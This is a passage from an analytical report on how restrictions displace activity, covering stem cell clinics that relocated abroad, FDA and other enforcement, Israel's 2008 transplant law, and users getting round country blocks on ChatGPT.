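This makes the displacement rate harder to measure. An evaluator who counted only cultured cells would see a steep fall in Colorado and an increase in the Cayman Islands, but miss the patients who switched to the same-day product at home. Those patients belong in the home figures, because the restriction neither stopped their treatment nor moved it abroad. An AI developer could similarly alter a model just enough to fall outside a rule's definition.

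### BioMark and Advanced Cell Therapeutics

The owners of BioMark International faced prison and left the United States. From 2002 the company sold stem cell injections to people with multiple sclerosis, motor neurone disease and other chronic illnesses, according to the FDA's *Fugitive Profile* of one owner. It shut down in 2003, according to *Testimony in supermodel stem cell fraud case* (2012), a post on a stem cell blog. In March 2006 a grand jury in Atlanta indicted the two owners on 51 counts of wire fraud and of distributing unapproved and misbranded drugs, as the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of Georgia announced in *Stem Cell Treatment Fraud Case Indicted* (2006).

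The owners had reportedly fled the country by the time they were treating patients in the Netherlands. They continued the business from South Africa under the name Advanced Cell Therapeutics, supplying cells to a doctor who ran a clinic in Rotterdam and had consulting rooms in central London. British patients with multiple sclerosis sometimes paid more than £10,000 at the Rotterdam clinic.

Part of the supply chain stayed in the United States. In The Independent's *Doctor struck off over 'pointless' MS treatment*, the doctor says he received vials from Advanced Cell Therapeutics in 2006 and learned only from a BBC programme that they were not meant for human use. The cells came from a supplier in California. He then stopped using the company's products and bought cells from Pakistan.

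Daily Maverick's *Recent extradition decision involving Nello Quagliani* (2022) reports that the South African co-owner fought extradition to the United States for more than a decade and won, and that he accuses the FDA of having targeted the couple unfairly. The doctor was easier to reach, even though the clinic was in Rotterdam, because he needed British registration to practise in London. Progress Educational Trust, a British charity, reports that the General Medical Council struck him off the medical register for exploiting vulnerable patients.

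### The XCell-Center

Cornelis Kleinbloesem, a Dutch entrepreneur, moved his business from the Netherlands to Germany and then tried to start again in the Middle East. In *Stem cell tourism*, MacGregor, Petersen and Munsie trace the first move to a Dutch moratorium on unproven stem cell treatments in 2006 and a licensing rule that took effect on 1 January 2007. Kleinbloesem had several months' notice and opened the XCell-Center in Germany early in 2007, during a transition period before clinics had to meet new European standards.

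Germany's appeal went beyond a gap in the law. The clinic rented floors in Catholic hospitals in Cologne and Düsseldorf, and its staff met patients at the airport. One Australian patient told MacGregor and colleagues that going to Germany was reassuring, as going to a poor country would not have been. The clinic's website claimed more than 3,500 patients, according to BMJ's *Stem cell treatment in Germany is under scrutiny after child's death*, and almost all of them were foreigners. About 25 a month came from Britain, according to *German stem cell clinic shut down amidst safety concerns*, a post by CIRM, California's stem cell funding agency.

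The clinic closed in 2011, after a toddler had died following an injection into the brain. MacGregor and colleagues write that the authorities told the clinic early that year to comply with new regulations, but a spokesman for the Paul Ehrlich Institute, the German regulator, told Progress Educational Trust that the law on stem cell treatments had not changed. Both accounts can be right, because Germany had adopted the European rules in 2009 and the clinic's transition period ended in January 2011. The XCell-Center did not apply for the licences it then needed, and in April the institute prohibited its procedures.

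Kleinbloesem's next business, Cells4Health, was based in Switzerland. Progress Educational Trust's *British lab working with controversial stem cell doctor* and MacGregor and colleagues describe a Beirut clinic that took patients' bone marrow, sent it to a London laboratory called Precious Cells for processing, and injected the returned cells. The laboratory had a British licence to extract and store stem cells but could not legally have used them to treat patients in Britain.

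The National's *Dubai stem cell marketer linked to baby death* gives a different account. Kleinbloesem told the newspaper that he ran no clinic and only referred patients to others, though he too said that Precious Cells processed the cells. The laboratory's founder denied any affiliation, and the Beirut surgeon named on the company's website said that their only contact had been a conversation over dinner. It is therefore uncertain how many patients, if any, received injections in Beirut. The Dubai health authority did order the company's local agent to stop operating after reporters showed it the connection.

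### China and India

Clinics have no reason to leave a country that doesn't enforce its rules. China has made stem cell laws and policies since 2003, but they were still not really enforced when *Regenerative medicine in China* reviewed them. Rosemann and Chaisinthop (2016), in *The pluralization of the international*, found that regulators in China and India endorsed controlled trials while hundreds of clinics there sold treatments without evidence from systematic studies. *The Indian regulatory framework and the surge of unproven stem cell therapies* reports that India's regulatory vacuum attracts medical tourists from developed countries.

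Some of these providers responded to criticism by setting up their own institutions. The Beijing neurosurgeon Hongyun Huang has sold experimental cell treatments since the early 2000s, and says he has treated several thousand patients from more than eighty countries. After scientists criticised him heavily in 2006, he founded an international association in 2007 that now has members in over forty countries, annual conferences and its own journal. The association argues that for many patients with degenerative nerve diseases, comparing their condition before and after treatment is a better test than a randomised trial. Doctors and entrepreneurs in the United States founded a similar society, with members in 35 countries. Rosemann and Chaisinthop interpret these networks as an attempt to create rival international standards.

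A clinic in such a network can tell patients that it follows international practice without relocating. So the quality of a substitute depends partly on reputation, which suppliers can build in a place that was already permissive.

Sipp's history of the trade describes a second wave of businesses that appeared after American authorities closed early sellers such as BioMark and prosecuted their owners. These businesses were often in developing economies and recruited patients from rich countries. Many were new companies, so tracking whether individual firms relocated would miss this other kind of displacement. Some of their patients would probably have gone to a clinic at home otherwise, but Sipp does not estimate how much of the second wave the closures caused.

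### Why some governments choose to be permissive

The anthropologist Sleeboom-Faulkner defines regulatory brokerage as the use of regulation to gain a competitive edge. In *Regulatory Brokerage and Its Regulatory Violence* (2025), she calls rules "regulatory capital" because a country can offer permissive rules to foreign partners in exchange for equipment, money or expertise. She distinguishes opportunistic brokerage, which exploits existing differences between countries' rules, from active brokerage, in which people lobby to change the rules.

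An Indian–Japanese company set up in Chennai in 2005 took an opportunistic approach to regulation. Its founders found Japanese rules slow and restrictive, so it isolated and multiplied cells for Indian hospitals, which gave the treatments. As a service supplier, the company avoided having to seek formal permission, and that responsibility fell on the hospitals. Celltex made a similar distinction in 2012, saying that it processed and stored cells but did not inject them.

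Governments sometimes help their companies in this way. In 2012 Kawasaki Heavy Industries wanted to show that its cell-processing robot could be used in a clinical trial, but it considered Japan's rules too slow. NEDO, a Japanese semi-governmental agency that promotes new technology, helped the company reach an agreement with a university in Bangkok. The university wanted the equipment, but its scientists refused to promise easy approval. One of them told Sleeboom-Faulkner that no scientist there wanted Thai regulation to show favouritism.

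Japan went further and changed its own law in 2013. A company can now sell a regenerative product for a limited time once it has shown that the product is safe and presumably works, and it collects the rest of the evidence from paying patients. Scientists with business interests led the campaign for the reform. The most prominent was also acting head of the cabinet's medical innovation office, president of the regenerative medicine society, founder of a cell therapy company and co-founder of the industry's lobby group. The government hoped to attract venture capital and foreign companies and to make scientists less dependent on public money. Industry groups forecast a domestic market of more than ¥3 trillion by 2050. So many foreign companies soon arrived that one scientist compared Japan to a common meadow where everyone comes to cut hay.

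South Korea approved the first stem cell products in 2011 and 2012, and Japanese officials cited those approvals as a reason to reform. Japan's law then prompted a new Korean one in 2019. Taiwan copied much of the Japanese system in 2018, and India allowed conditional approval in 2019. Sleeboom-Faulkner calls this a regulatory cascade. Sipp and Sleeboom-Faulkner (2019) warn in *Downgrading of regulation in regenerative medicine* that this kind of economic competition threatens the principle that a product must work before anyone sells it. When China proposed in 2019 to let hospitals charge for some cell treatments, the president of the International Society for Stem Cell Research wrote that the draft would "attract unscrupulous actors".

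Some countries have tightened their rules or held back from loosening them. South Korea added long-term follow-up of patients to its law after a company mixed up the ingredients of a gene therapy. Australia tightened its rules and banned advertising directly to patients in 2019. A bill to bring the Japanese approach to the United States died in committee, although Congress later created a faster route for some cell therapies. Sleeboom-Faulkner attributes part of this restraint to concern about reputation. Permissive rules attract business only while patients and foreign companies trust the country, so a government that loosens them too far loses that business.

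Her evidence consists mainly of interviews and policy documents, which show what officials and scientists said they wanted. It is weaker evidence that competition decided the outcome, rather than an ageing population or pressure from patients, and she writes that the sequence was not inevitable. Most of her examples also concern companies seeking trials or approval, not clinics escaping a ban. The two are connected, however. Critics of Japan's 2013 registration law argue that it gave unsafe clinics a larger official market, because patients mistake registration for approval.

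Income from medical travel is probably a weaker motive for national governments. At the XCell-Center's prices of €3,000 to €10,000 or more, 3,500 patients would have brought in between €10 million and €35 million over about three years. That is trivial for the German state but a lot for a hospital with floors to rent, so a hospital, a city or a regional politician can have a stronger interest in a permissive rule than the country has. In Texas, the pressure came from the governor. In 2017, after Celltex had moved its injections to Cancún, the state passed another law to let chronically and terminally ill patients receive stem cell treatment in Texas.

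### What moved, what stayed and what set the destination

The injections left the restricting country in every case of relocation. The other parts of each business were spread across several places.

| Business | Injections | Cells | Recruitment | Owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celltex | Cancún | Houston | Houston | Houston |
| RNL Bio, before 2012 | Japan and China | Seoul | Not reported | Seoul |
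| Regenerative Sciences, cultured product | Cayman Islands | Not reported | Not reported | Colorado |
| Advanced Cell Therapeutics | Rotterdam | California | London | South Africa |
| Cells4Health | Beirut (disputed) | London (disputed) | Agent in Dubai | Switzerland |

How much of a business moves seems to depend on the penalty for staying. Celltex received a warning letter about one activity, moved that activity and left its headquarters where it was. The owners of BioMark faced criminal charges and went abroad themselves. With so few cases this is only a hypothesis, but it makes sense, because a company that can satisfy the regulator by moving one activity has no reason to move the rest.

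A regulator cannot always stop the part of a treatment operation that stays in its country. The FDA could inspect Celltex's laboratory, but the company had registered it and had permission to export what it made. To stop the laboratory's work, the United States would have needed a rule against preparing cells for treatments abroad that it did not allow at home. The authorities that acted in the cases of the Rotterdam doctor and the Dubai agent already controlled a licence that each person needed, and neither authority belonged to the country that had imposed the original restriction. Payments are the least documented part. Celltex collected its storage fees in Houston, and the XCell-Center required payment before treatment, but the published accounts rarely name the banks or card companies involved.

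Businesses needed a gap in the law, but distance, reputation and personal connections decided which gap they used. Cancún is a short flight from Houston, and Rotterdam is close to London. RNL's partners were in neighbouring countries, and one of BioMark's owners returned to the country of his birth. Providers also wanted somewhere that patients would trust, which is why both Celltex and the XCell-Center operated inside ordinary hospitals. The legal gaps could be temporary. The XCell-Center lasted about four years, and Japan's usefulness to RNL changed when Japanese law did.

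### What the published cases leave out

The businesses in this record became known because something about them was newsworthy, such as a governor among the patients, a child's death or a long extradition fight. A clinic that quietly closed after a warning would be unlikely to attract news coverage. *Current and emerging global themes in the bioethics of regenerative medicine* notes documented instances of clinics moving to less regulated jurisdictions, which shows that clinics do move but not how often.

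Press coverage can greatly overstate how often clinics relocate. In a hypothetical case, regulators order 100 clinics to stop, and 10 move abroad while 90 close. If reporters write about 8 of the clinics that moved and 4 of those that closed, two-thirds of the published cases will be relocations, although only a tenth of the clinics moved. Relocations can also be undercounted. BioMark changed its name, and its move might have looked like a closure if prosecutors had not been looking for its owners.

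Accounts of patients have the same problem. MacGregor and colleagues interviewed Australians who had travelled for treatment, so their study cannot show how many others considered travelling but gave up. No account of the XCell-Center's closure traces what happened to the 25 British patients a month who would otherwise have gone there. They may have found another clinic, returned to their own doctors or spent the money on something else, and the displacement rate depends on how many did each.

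The cases are therefore better evidence of what a business keeps at home when it moves than of how likely it is to move. To estimate that likelihood, researchers would need to list all the clinics operating before a ban and find out what happened to each, including those nobody wrote about.

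## What enforcement against unproven therapies achieved

Most sellers of unproven therapies never moved abroad, so news stories about those that did are weak evidence about whether enforcement reduced harm. Measuring that requires counts from before and after each action, which are rare for stem cell treatments. Better counts exist for a related trade, kidney transplants that patients buy abroad, which Israel restricted in 2008. The table lists the main enforcement tools by result, starting with the clearest declines.

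| Tool | Measured result | Effect on harm |
|---|---|---|
| Ending insurance payments for illegal transplants abroad (Israel, 2008) | Transplants abroad fell from 155 in 2006 to 35 in 2011 | Fell, but other countries' bans explain part of it |
| Closing a destination to foreign patients (Philippines) | Foreign kidney recipients fell from 531 in 2007 to 2 in 2011 | Fell for foreigners, while the local trade continued |
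| Court injunctions (United States, 2019 and 2026) | Courts ordered two clinic groups to stop | Cannot be judged, because other sellers can change products |
| Warning letters during a grace period (United States, 2017–2021) | Known clinics rose from 570 to 2,754 | No sign of a fall |
| Registering clinics instead of banning them (Japan, 2014) | Foreign companies gained a legal route to patients | Cannot be judged, but some treatment moved in |
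| Limits on online advertising (Google, 2019) | Thousands of clinics still marketed themselves online in 2021 | Cannot be judged |
| State laws that loosen access (Texas, 2017; Florida, 2025) | Texas clinics need not report until 2027 | Cannot be judged |

### Warning letters and a grace period

An FDA warning letter tells a company that it is breaking the law and asks it to fix the problem. It carries no fine, but the agency can follow it with a lawsuit. In 2017 the FDA announced a new framework for cell therapies and began a period of "enforcement discretion", in which it would act only against the worst sellers and give the others time to find out whether their products needed approval. The period lasted three and a half years, until May 2021.

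The trade grew quickly in those years. RAPS's *In US, unlicensed stem cell clinic numbers keep climbing* reports the counts of Leigh Turner, a professor at the University of California, Irvine, who searches for businesses that advertise unapproved stem cell treatments directly to patients. His counts rose from 351 businesses with 570 clinics in 2016 to 1,480 businesses with 2,754 clinics by 31 March 2021.

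Some of that growth comes from better searching, since the 2016 count used narrower methods. But even if the 2016 search missed half of all clinics, the number would still have more than doubled. The search would have had to miss almost four clinics in five to explain the whole increase.

Turner told RAPS that FDA action drove some businesses out of the market but that far more entered it. He blamed profits and weak enforcement, saying sellers know the agency will probably never act against them.

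The grace period did not bring many sellers into the approval system either. Citeline's *FDA Ups Pressure On Stem Cell Therapy Makers* describes the FDA's frustration that so few had applied. The stem cell biologist Paul Knoepfler, who has followed the clinics for years, said the FDA did "surprisingly little" about them after the period ended, according to Medical Brief, a South African news digest.

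Turner's counts cannot show whether the trade would have grown even faster without the letters, because there is no comparison group. The counts also don't measure harm. More than 85 percent of the businesses in 2021 claimed to treat pain, while about 1.5 percent, or roughly 22, claimed to treat children with cerebral palsy or autism. Closing those 22 might prevent a good deal of harm without visibly changing the total.

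Sellers also responded quickly to new demand. Turner, Martinez and colleagues (2023), in *Businesses marketing purported stem cell treatments and exosome therapies for COVID-19*, found 38 businesses offering such products for COVID-19 through 60 clinics. Nearly all targeted people with long COVID, and the average listed price was $11,322. More than three-quarters of the clinics were in the United States and Mexico, so American patients could buy an unproven treatment on either side of the border, and weak enforcement at home gave them little reason to travel.

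### Injunctions against two clinic groups

Since 2019 the FDA has won injunctions against two groups of clinics, one in Florida and one in California. A company that disobeys an injunction risks punishment for contempt of court. Both groups sold stromal vascular fraction, a mixture of cells that a clinic extracts from a patient's fat and injects back into the patient. The clinics argued that the procedure was surgery, not drug manufacturing.

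In the Florida case, the clinics responded inadequately to the FDA's notices and a warning letter between 2015 and 2017. RAPS (2019) reports that the judge granted the injunction partly because the clinics were reasonably likely to keep breaking the law. An appeals court upheld the decision in 2021.

The California case took much longer. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Confirms Certain Stem Cell Products Require FDA Premarket Approval* (2024), the FDA inspected the clinics in 2017 and sued in 2018. In *United States of America v. California Stem Cell Treatment Center, Inc* (2022), a federal district court ruled for the clinics. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed that ruling in September 2024, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in October 2025. In November 2026, Foong's *At last* reported a permanent injunction, nine years after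 the inspections.

*California Stem Cell obtains complete defense ruling in FDA enforcement action* (2023), by the clinics' lawyers at Jones Day, reports that the clinics had treated more than 14,000 patients since 2010, or about 1,100 a year. At that pace, they would have treated around 9,000 more people between the FDA's lawsuit and the injunction. This estimate is rough, because the patient count comes from an interested party and the pace may have slowed after the 2024 ruling. Nobody has published how many of those patients were injured.

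The 2022 defeat may also have weakened enforcement elsewhere. Knoepfler expected it to make the FDA more cautious about acting against unproven clinics in general and to embolden some clinics.

The FDA's final court victory covers only part of the trade. Knoepfler (2025), in *FDA secures major win as SCOTUS lets stem cell clinic ruling stand*, estimates that as many as 300 firms were selling fat cell injections, about a fifth of the businesses on Turner's 2021 list. He expects many of them to change products. Some may offer platelet-rich plasma, a concentrate of the patient's own blood that doctors often use for joint problems. To his knowledge, the FDA has never treated it as a drug. Others may turn to bone marrow cells, which the agency has mostly tolerated for orthopaedic uses, or to products made from umbilical cords and other birth tissue, which are cheap but have drawn many warning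 letters.

This would be displacement between products within the country, and the harm ratio could be above or below 1. Fat cells come from the patient, so a contaminated preparation usually injures one person, but a supplier of birth-tissue products sells to many clinics, so a contaminated batch can injure patients in several states. A clinic that switched from fat cells to platelet-rich plasma would probably reduce the risk, and one that switched to cord products might increase it.

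Hank Greely, a Stanford law professor whom Knoepfler consulted, warned that "there are no final victories" in this field. The Supreme Court did not rule on the merits, and Greely said that a later FDA could stop enforcing its position or Congress could change the law.

### State laws and the FDA in 2026

While the FDA was in court, several states were making access easier. Texas did so in 2017 with House Bill 810, which also required clinics to report their procedures to the state medical board from 2019. Legislators then postponed the start of reporting to 2027 (Venkatesh and Matthews, 2022, *Making Stem Cell Interventions and Advertisements Safer and More Effective in Texas*). Texas would therefore begin collecting the information needed to judge the law's results ten years after loosening its rules.

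In 2025 Florida joined what Knoepfler describes as a growing number of states with laws declaring that certain stem cells, mainly from birth tissue, do not need FDA approval. Federal law overrides these laws, so a Florida clinic that relies on the state law could still face federal action. But a state law can still weaken enforcement, because a medical board is unlikely to discipline a doctor for something the legislature has just endorsed. Turner thinks it would affect the trade if some doctors lost their medical licences, and permissive state laws make that less likely.

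Federal policy in 2026 is mixed. The FDA continued to send warning letters, including one in February to a Nevada clinic whose website advertised umbilical cord cells. On 14 August, it told an Arizona supplier that its umbilical cord products were unapproved drugs (*R3 Medical Companies*, 2026). That letter came eight months after inspectors finished their visit in December 2025.

According to *FDA in Flux* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Mintz, the head of the FDA centre that regulates cell products left in April and the agency's commissioner left in May. In January the commissioner had announced a more flexible review of all new cell and gene therapies. That change affects developers who apply for approval, not clinics that avoid it, although easier approval might lead a few sellers to apply.

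On 28 October the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., proposed easier access to unapproved peptides, short chains of amino acids that sellers promote for wellness. *RFK Jr. seeks easier access to unproven peptides* (Perrone, 2026) reports that FDA scientists had warned about the peptides' safety. A year earlier, Knoepfler had suggested that fat cell clinics might turn to peptides. If the proposal takes effect, the government will have given these clinics a substitute for the product it closed to them. Kennedy has himself travelled for treatment, and reported receiving unproven birth-related stem cells in Antigua.

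### Registration and narrower exemptions in other countries

Japan's 2013 registration law took effect in 2014. A register can give a government a list of who offers treatment, which the United States lacks, and the government can compare injuries against that list. The official number of clinics also rises when existing sellers register, so a growing register does not show that more people are receiving treatment. Because the law left clinics open, it gave Japanese patients no new reason to go abroad. The clearest movement was into Japan, as when a Korean company gained permission to treat patients in Fukuoka.

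Australia had exempted cells that a doctor removed from a patient and returned to the same patient, but it narrowed that exemption in 2018 and 2019. In 2019, Canada's health department announced that it regarded such cell treatments as drugs that needed its authorisation. These changes resemble the FDA's position on fat cells, but they did not depend on winning a long court case against each seller.

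Comparing the number of Australian clinics before and after the change is also difficult because researchers usually find clinics through their advertising, and Australia banned advertising directly to patients. A clinic that deleted its web page but kept injecting people would disappear from the count. A better evaluation would combine advertising searches with insurance or hospital records of complications and foreign clinics' figures on Australian patients.

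### Advertisers, medical boards and warnings to patients

Intermediaries can act faster than courts. Google announced in 2019 that it would no longer accept advertisements for unproven cell therapies, and Venkatesh and Matthews welcomed such policies. But Turner still found 2,754 clinics through their online marketing about a year and a half later. The ban applies to advertisements that Google sells, so a clinic can still keep its own website, appear in ordinary search results and post videos of satisfied patients. The ban might have reduced the number of customers each clinic attracted, which a count of clinics does not measure.

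Clinics also recruit outside Google's platforms. Dorothy O'Connell, a Texan with arthritis, went to a clinic near Houston in 2018 after seeing an advertisement in a local newspaper. Neither she nor her daughter knew that the FDA had not approved the clinic's injections.

Sellers can also use ClinicalTrials.gov, the American register of medical trials, to list studies that charge patients to take part. Venkatesh and Matthews point out that no regulator checks the listings before they are published. Patients may still take a listing as a sign of official approval. The government could remove this advantage for sellers without taking any clinic to court.

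Patient lawsuits and professional discipline both depend on someone connecting an injury to a particular treatment. The doctor who treated patients in Rotterdam lost his British registration, but one case cannot show how many other doctors stopped offering unproven therapies. Discipline probably has the most effect on doctors with a profitable ordinary practice to lose.

Warnings are meant to reduce demand instead of supply. Some American states require clinics to display notices that their treatments lack approval, and Venkatesh and Matthews recommend the same for Texas. Many clinics mention the FDA in their advertising in ways that imply its support, and the notices would correct that impression. They would have less effect on patients who know that a treatment is unproven and want it anyway. Doctors could advise these patients, but many do not follow the research closely and are reluctant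 to do so.

### Injuries at home and abroad

The best-known American injuries are to the eyes. In 2017 doctors reported in the New England Journal of Medicine that three women with macular degeneration, a disease of the retina, had suffered severe vision loss after a Florida clinic injected cells from their fat into both eyes. Knoepfler links such injuries to the FDA's case against the Florida clinics.

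Infections have affected more people. O'Connell was injected with a contaminated umbilical cord product that the company Liveyon sold to clinics in several states. In 2018 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) described 12 infected patients in Texas, Florida and Arizona, and Liveyon withdrew the product that year. In 2024 the CDC reported that three patients from Arizona and Colorado were infected with *Mycobacterium abscessus*, a bacterium that resists many antibiotics, after stem cell injections in Mexico.

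The two CDC figures do not show that treatment at home is four times as dangerous, because the published reports do not give the number of people who received Liveyon's product or the number of Americans who had injections in Mexico. If 12,000 people received Liveyon's product and 300 had injections in Mexico, the risk was ten times higher in Mexico, but if those numbers were reversed, the Mexican injections were far safer.

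Venkatesh and Matthews cite more than 400 patients whose injuries appeared in journals or the press between 2004 and 2020, or about 24 a year. By a rough estimate, 60,000 patients are treated worldwide each year, so the rate of harm would be one in 2,500, which is too low to believe. Doctors who treat a complication do not have to report it to the FDA, and they often do not know what the clinic injected. Researchers have found more complaints on social media and other websites than in the FDA's own reporting system. Underreporting is probably worse for foreign clinics, since a patient may fall ill after returning and never mention the trip.

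Organ transplants allow a much better comparison. Taiwan has compulsory health insurance, and transplant patients need lifelong drugs to prevent organ rejection. In *The outcomes and controversies of transplant tourism*, Tsai, Huang and colleagues (2017) looked for people who received these drugs but had no record of a transplant in Taiwan. They identified 2,518 people who had received kidneys abroad between 1998 and mid-2009, compared with 2,381 who had received them at home. Nearly all of those who went abroad had probably gone to China, which supplied almost every overseas organ in an earlier government survey.

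Ten years after the operation, 83 percent of patients who had it at home were alive, compared with 73 percent of those who had gone abroad, so the risk of death was about 1.6 times as high abroad. But the travellers were older and sicker. After adjustment for age, sex, other illnesses and time on dialysis, their death rate was only 1.1 times as high, and the difference could easily have been due to chance. For liver patients with cancer, the adjusted death rate abroad remained 2.65 times as high. Tsai and colleagues suggest that Chinese hospitals accepted patients whose cancer was too advanced for a transplant in Taiwan.

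The harm ratio for kidneys was close to 1 when the researchers compared similar patients, while the simple comparison suggested a much more dangerous trade. The ratio leaves out patients who died abroad, because they never entered the Taiwanese records, but the researchers tried to compensate by also excluding early deaths at home. It also covers only recipients, even though many of the organs came from executed prisoners. The same method would not find stem cell patients, because they need no lifelong drug that would reveal where they had been.

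### Israel's transplant law

For years, Israeli health insurers paid for kidney transplants abroad, even when the patient had bought the organ. Efrat (2013), in *The rise and decline of Israel's participation in the global organ trade*, attributes the policy to pleas from desperate patients facing an organ shortage at home and to a wish to save money. The payments allowed people of all incomes to travel for transplants.

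A law Israel passed in 2008 banned organ trafficking and allowed insurers to pay for a transplant abroad only if the operation complied with both the host country's law and Israel's (Berzon, 2018, *Israel's 2008 Organ Transplant Law*). The law also reimbursed living donors for their costs and gave registered donors some priority if they needed an organ.

The number of Israelis who received kidneys abroad fell 77 percent, from 155 in 2006 to 35 in 2011, according to *Impact of legal measures prevent transplant tourism* (Padilla, Danovitch and Lavee, 2013). *Effect of a legal initiative on deceased- and living-donor kidney transplantation* (Ashkenazi, Rahamimov and colleagues, 2013) reports a similar drop, from a median of 143 a year in 2006–2008 to fewer than 45 in 2009–2011. Some of the remaining transplants were legal, because insurers continued to pay for organs from dead donors in a few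 countries.

Two things besides the payment rule could explain the fall. The first is the supply of organs abroad. Between 2001 and 2007, 752 Israelis received kidneys in the Philippines and China, and both countries restricted the trade at about the same time as Israel. The number of foreigners who received kidneys in the Philippines fell from 531 in 2007 to 2 in 2011, and China passed a transplant law in 2007. Padilla and colleagues call the joint experience of Israel and the Philippines a "natural experiment", but it is a poor one for measuring the effect of Israel's law, because neither country is an unaffected comparison for the other.

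Taiwan is a more useful comparison because its patients also relied on China. Overseas kidney transplants there peaked at 374 in 2005 and declined from 2007 to 2014, but Taiwan did not make it a crime for patients to buy organs abroad until 2015. A witness before Canada's parliament (openparliament.ca) credited legislation with the fall in both Israel and Taiwan and said that Taiwan's earlier ethical guidelines had not worked well, but Taiwan's decline began years before the 2015 law. Tsai and colleagues mention ethical pressure and an earlier ban on doctors acting as brokers, but they also found in a local survey that prices had doubled or even tripled after China's law. Israel would probably have seen some decline without changing its insurance rules.

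The second possible explanation is that more Israelis could get a kidney at home. Transplants from living donors rose from a median of 56 a year before the law to 78 after it, with a peak of 117 in 2011. The law was not the only cause of that rise. A religious charity arranged 463 of the 1,032 living donations between 2009 and 2016, according to Berzon.

Donation at home cannot account for most of the fall in transplants abroad, because most of the fall came before donations surged. According to The Forward's *Israel Sees Spike in Organ Donation*, the 117 transplants in 2011 were 64 percent more than in 2010, so there were about 71 in 2010. The median of fewer than 45 transplants abroad means that the number had already dropped that low in 2009 or 2010. The country's kidney waiting list also grew from 490 people in 2006 to 690 in 2010. Some patients who would once have travelled were probably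 waiting on dialysis, and the count of transplants abroad does not include them.

Some direct evidence suggests that the payment rule mattered. *The Science and Social Necessity of Deceased Organ Donation* describes a case in which an Israeli court dismissed a suit against an insurer that had refused to pay for a transplant in Kosovo. Patients were evidently still finding new destinations after the old ones closed, and more could have gone if insurers had paid. The rule probably caused a substantial part of the fall, but the published figures are not enough to separate its effect from that of the closures in China and the Philippines.

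The rule was easy to enforce because the insurers were few, based in Israel and already regulated, and because most families cannot afford a transplant on their own. Stem cell patients usually pay out of pocket, as the Houston father did when he sold his rental property, so there is no insurer to stop. The same is true of most people who use a foreign AI service, which may charge a small monthly fee or nothing.

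## Forecasting use of an AI service that is blocked by country

When a provider blocks a country, some people there keep using the same model, since getting around the block takes minutes and may cost nothing. A forecaster has to estimate how much use will continue and by whom, because the people who continue are rarely typical of earlier users. Some users will switch to another model instead, which needs a separate forecast.

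A provider usually cannot check nationality, as Anthropic found in June 2026. It infers a user's country from signs such as their internet address, phone number and payment card. Users get around the block with a VPN, an account opened in a permitted country, or a reseller that passes on their requests. A VPN user may still have their own account, while a reseller's customer uses the reseller's accounts and is hidden from the provider.

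### Italy, March and April 2023

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, saying OpenAI had no legal basis for the mass collection of personal data to train its models. The service returned on 28 April, after OpenAI responded to the complaints. Two economists used the interruption to study programmers on GitHub, a website where developers store and share code. Their paper has two versions, with very different results.

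The first version of *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared more than 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France. It reported that Italian developers' output fell by about 50 percent in the first two working days after the ban and then recovered. That figure covers only releases, which are finished versions of a program that others can download, and these are rare. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, about 2.4 percent made a release on a given day, and the ban lowered that by 1.2 percentage points. Broader measures of these users' output did not change significantly, and users who listed no organisation showed no effect on any measure.

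*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) replaced the first version and dropped its claim of a 50 percent fall. It covered more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison countries, and recorded whether each user did any productive work on GitHub on each of the four working days before and after the ban. Overall output did not change. Less experienced users, defined as those who had opened their accounts in 2017 or later, became more active, by about 2 percentage points from a base of 23 percent. Project owners also accepted more of the changes these users proposed. Users with older accounts closed fewer issues, the bug reports and requests that make up much of the routine work on GitHub.

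When Kreitmeir and Raschky corrected for testing many outcomes at once, the rise in accepted changes remained strong, the rise in activity became much weaker, and the fall in closed issues among experienced users was no longer statistically significant. Account age is also a crude measure of skill. The economists suspect that ChatGPT's wrong answers had been wasting beginners' time, and they cite a test in which it answered 52 percent of 517 programming questions incorrectly. Models in 2026 write far better code, so a block today would probably set beginners back somewhat and give them more reason to get round it.

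Both versions found that Italians looked for ways around the ban, which is the most important result for forecasting. Compared with an estimate based on other EU countries, Italian searches about VPNs were 52 points higher on the first working day after the ban and about 21 points higher on average over that week. These points are from Google's index, which measures searches relative to their peak in the period, not as a share of all searches. Use of hard-to-detect entry points to Tor, a network that hides a user's location, rose by about 9 percent and stayed higher all week.

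Neither figure is enough to estimate how many people kept using ChatGPT. The surge in VPN searches faded within a few days, which could mean that people had found a VPN or that they had given up. The rise in Tor use suggests that some people got around the block, but few people use Tor. The ban also lasted only four weeks, and people who expect a service to return soon may just wait.

Employees probably complied more than private users did. Kreitmeir and Raschky note that many organisations forbid VPNs and Tor on their devices and networks. Share prices give some indirect support. According to Mirova's *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, a summary of a study by Bertomeu, Lin, Liu and Ni, Italian companies with more exposure to generative AI underperformed matched European companies by about 9 percent during the ban. If investors had expected every company to keep using the service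 through VPNs, the ban should have had little effect on share prices. But a month without a chatbot cannot plausibly cost a company that much of its value, so investors were probably also worried that Italy would restrict AI for much longer.

### Scientists in countries without ChatGPT

OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, Russia or Iran, and the block there was long-lasting. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, estimated how many scientists in those countries used it anyway. They searched the abstracts of preprints, which are papers posted online before a journal has reviewed them, for words that early versions of ChatGPT overused, such as "delve" and "intricate".

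The researchers took thousands of abstracts written before ChatGPT existed and asked ChatGPT to polish them. They then trained four standard text classifiers to tell the originals from the polished versions. Each classifier estimated the probability that a new abstract had been polished, and the researchers counted the abstract as ChatGPT-assisted if the four estimates averaged above one half. They trained and tested the system separately on biomedical preprints and on preprints from fields such as physics, mathematics and computer science.

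In tests on unseen abstracts, the system wrongly flagged 2.1 percent of unpolished biomedical abstracts and missed 3.7 percent of polished ones. In the other fields, the rates were 3.9 and 7.3 percent. Bao and colleagues also tested the method on 70 journal papers whose authors had declared using AI for writing. It detected nearly all of them, while the commercial detector GPTZero detected about a quarter.

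By August 2023 the system flagged about 12.6 percent of all abstracts. It flagged 22.29 percent of those from China and 11.07 percent of those from countries where ChatGPT was available. A forecaster can check whether classifier errors could explain the gap:

corrected share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) ÷ (1 − false alarm rate − miss rate)

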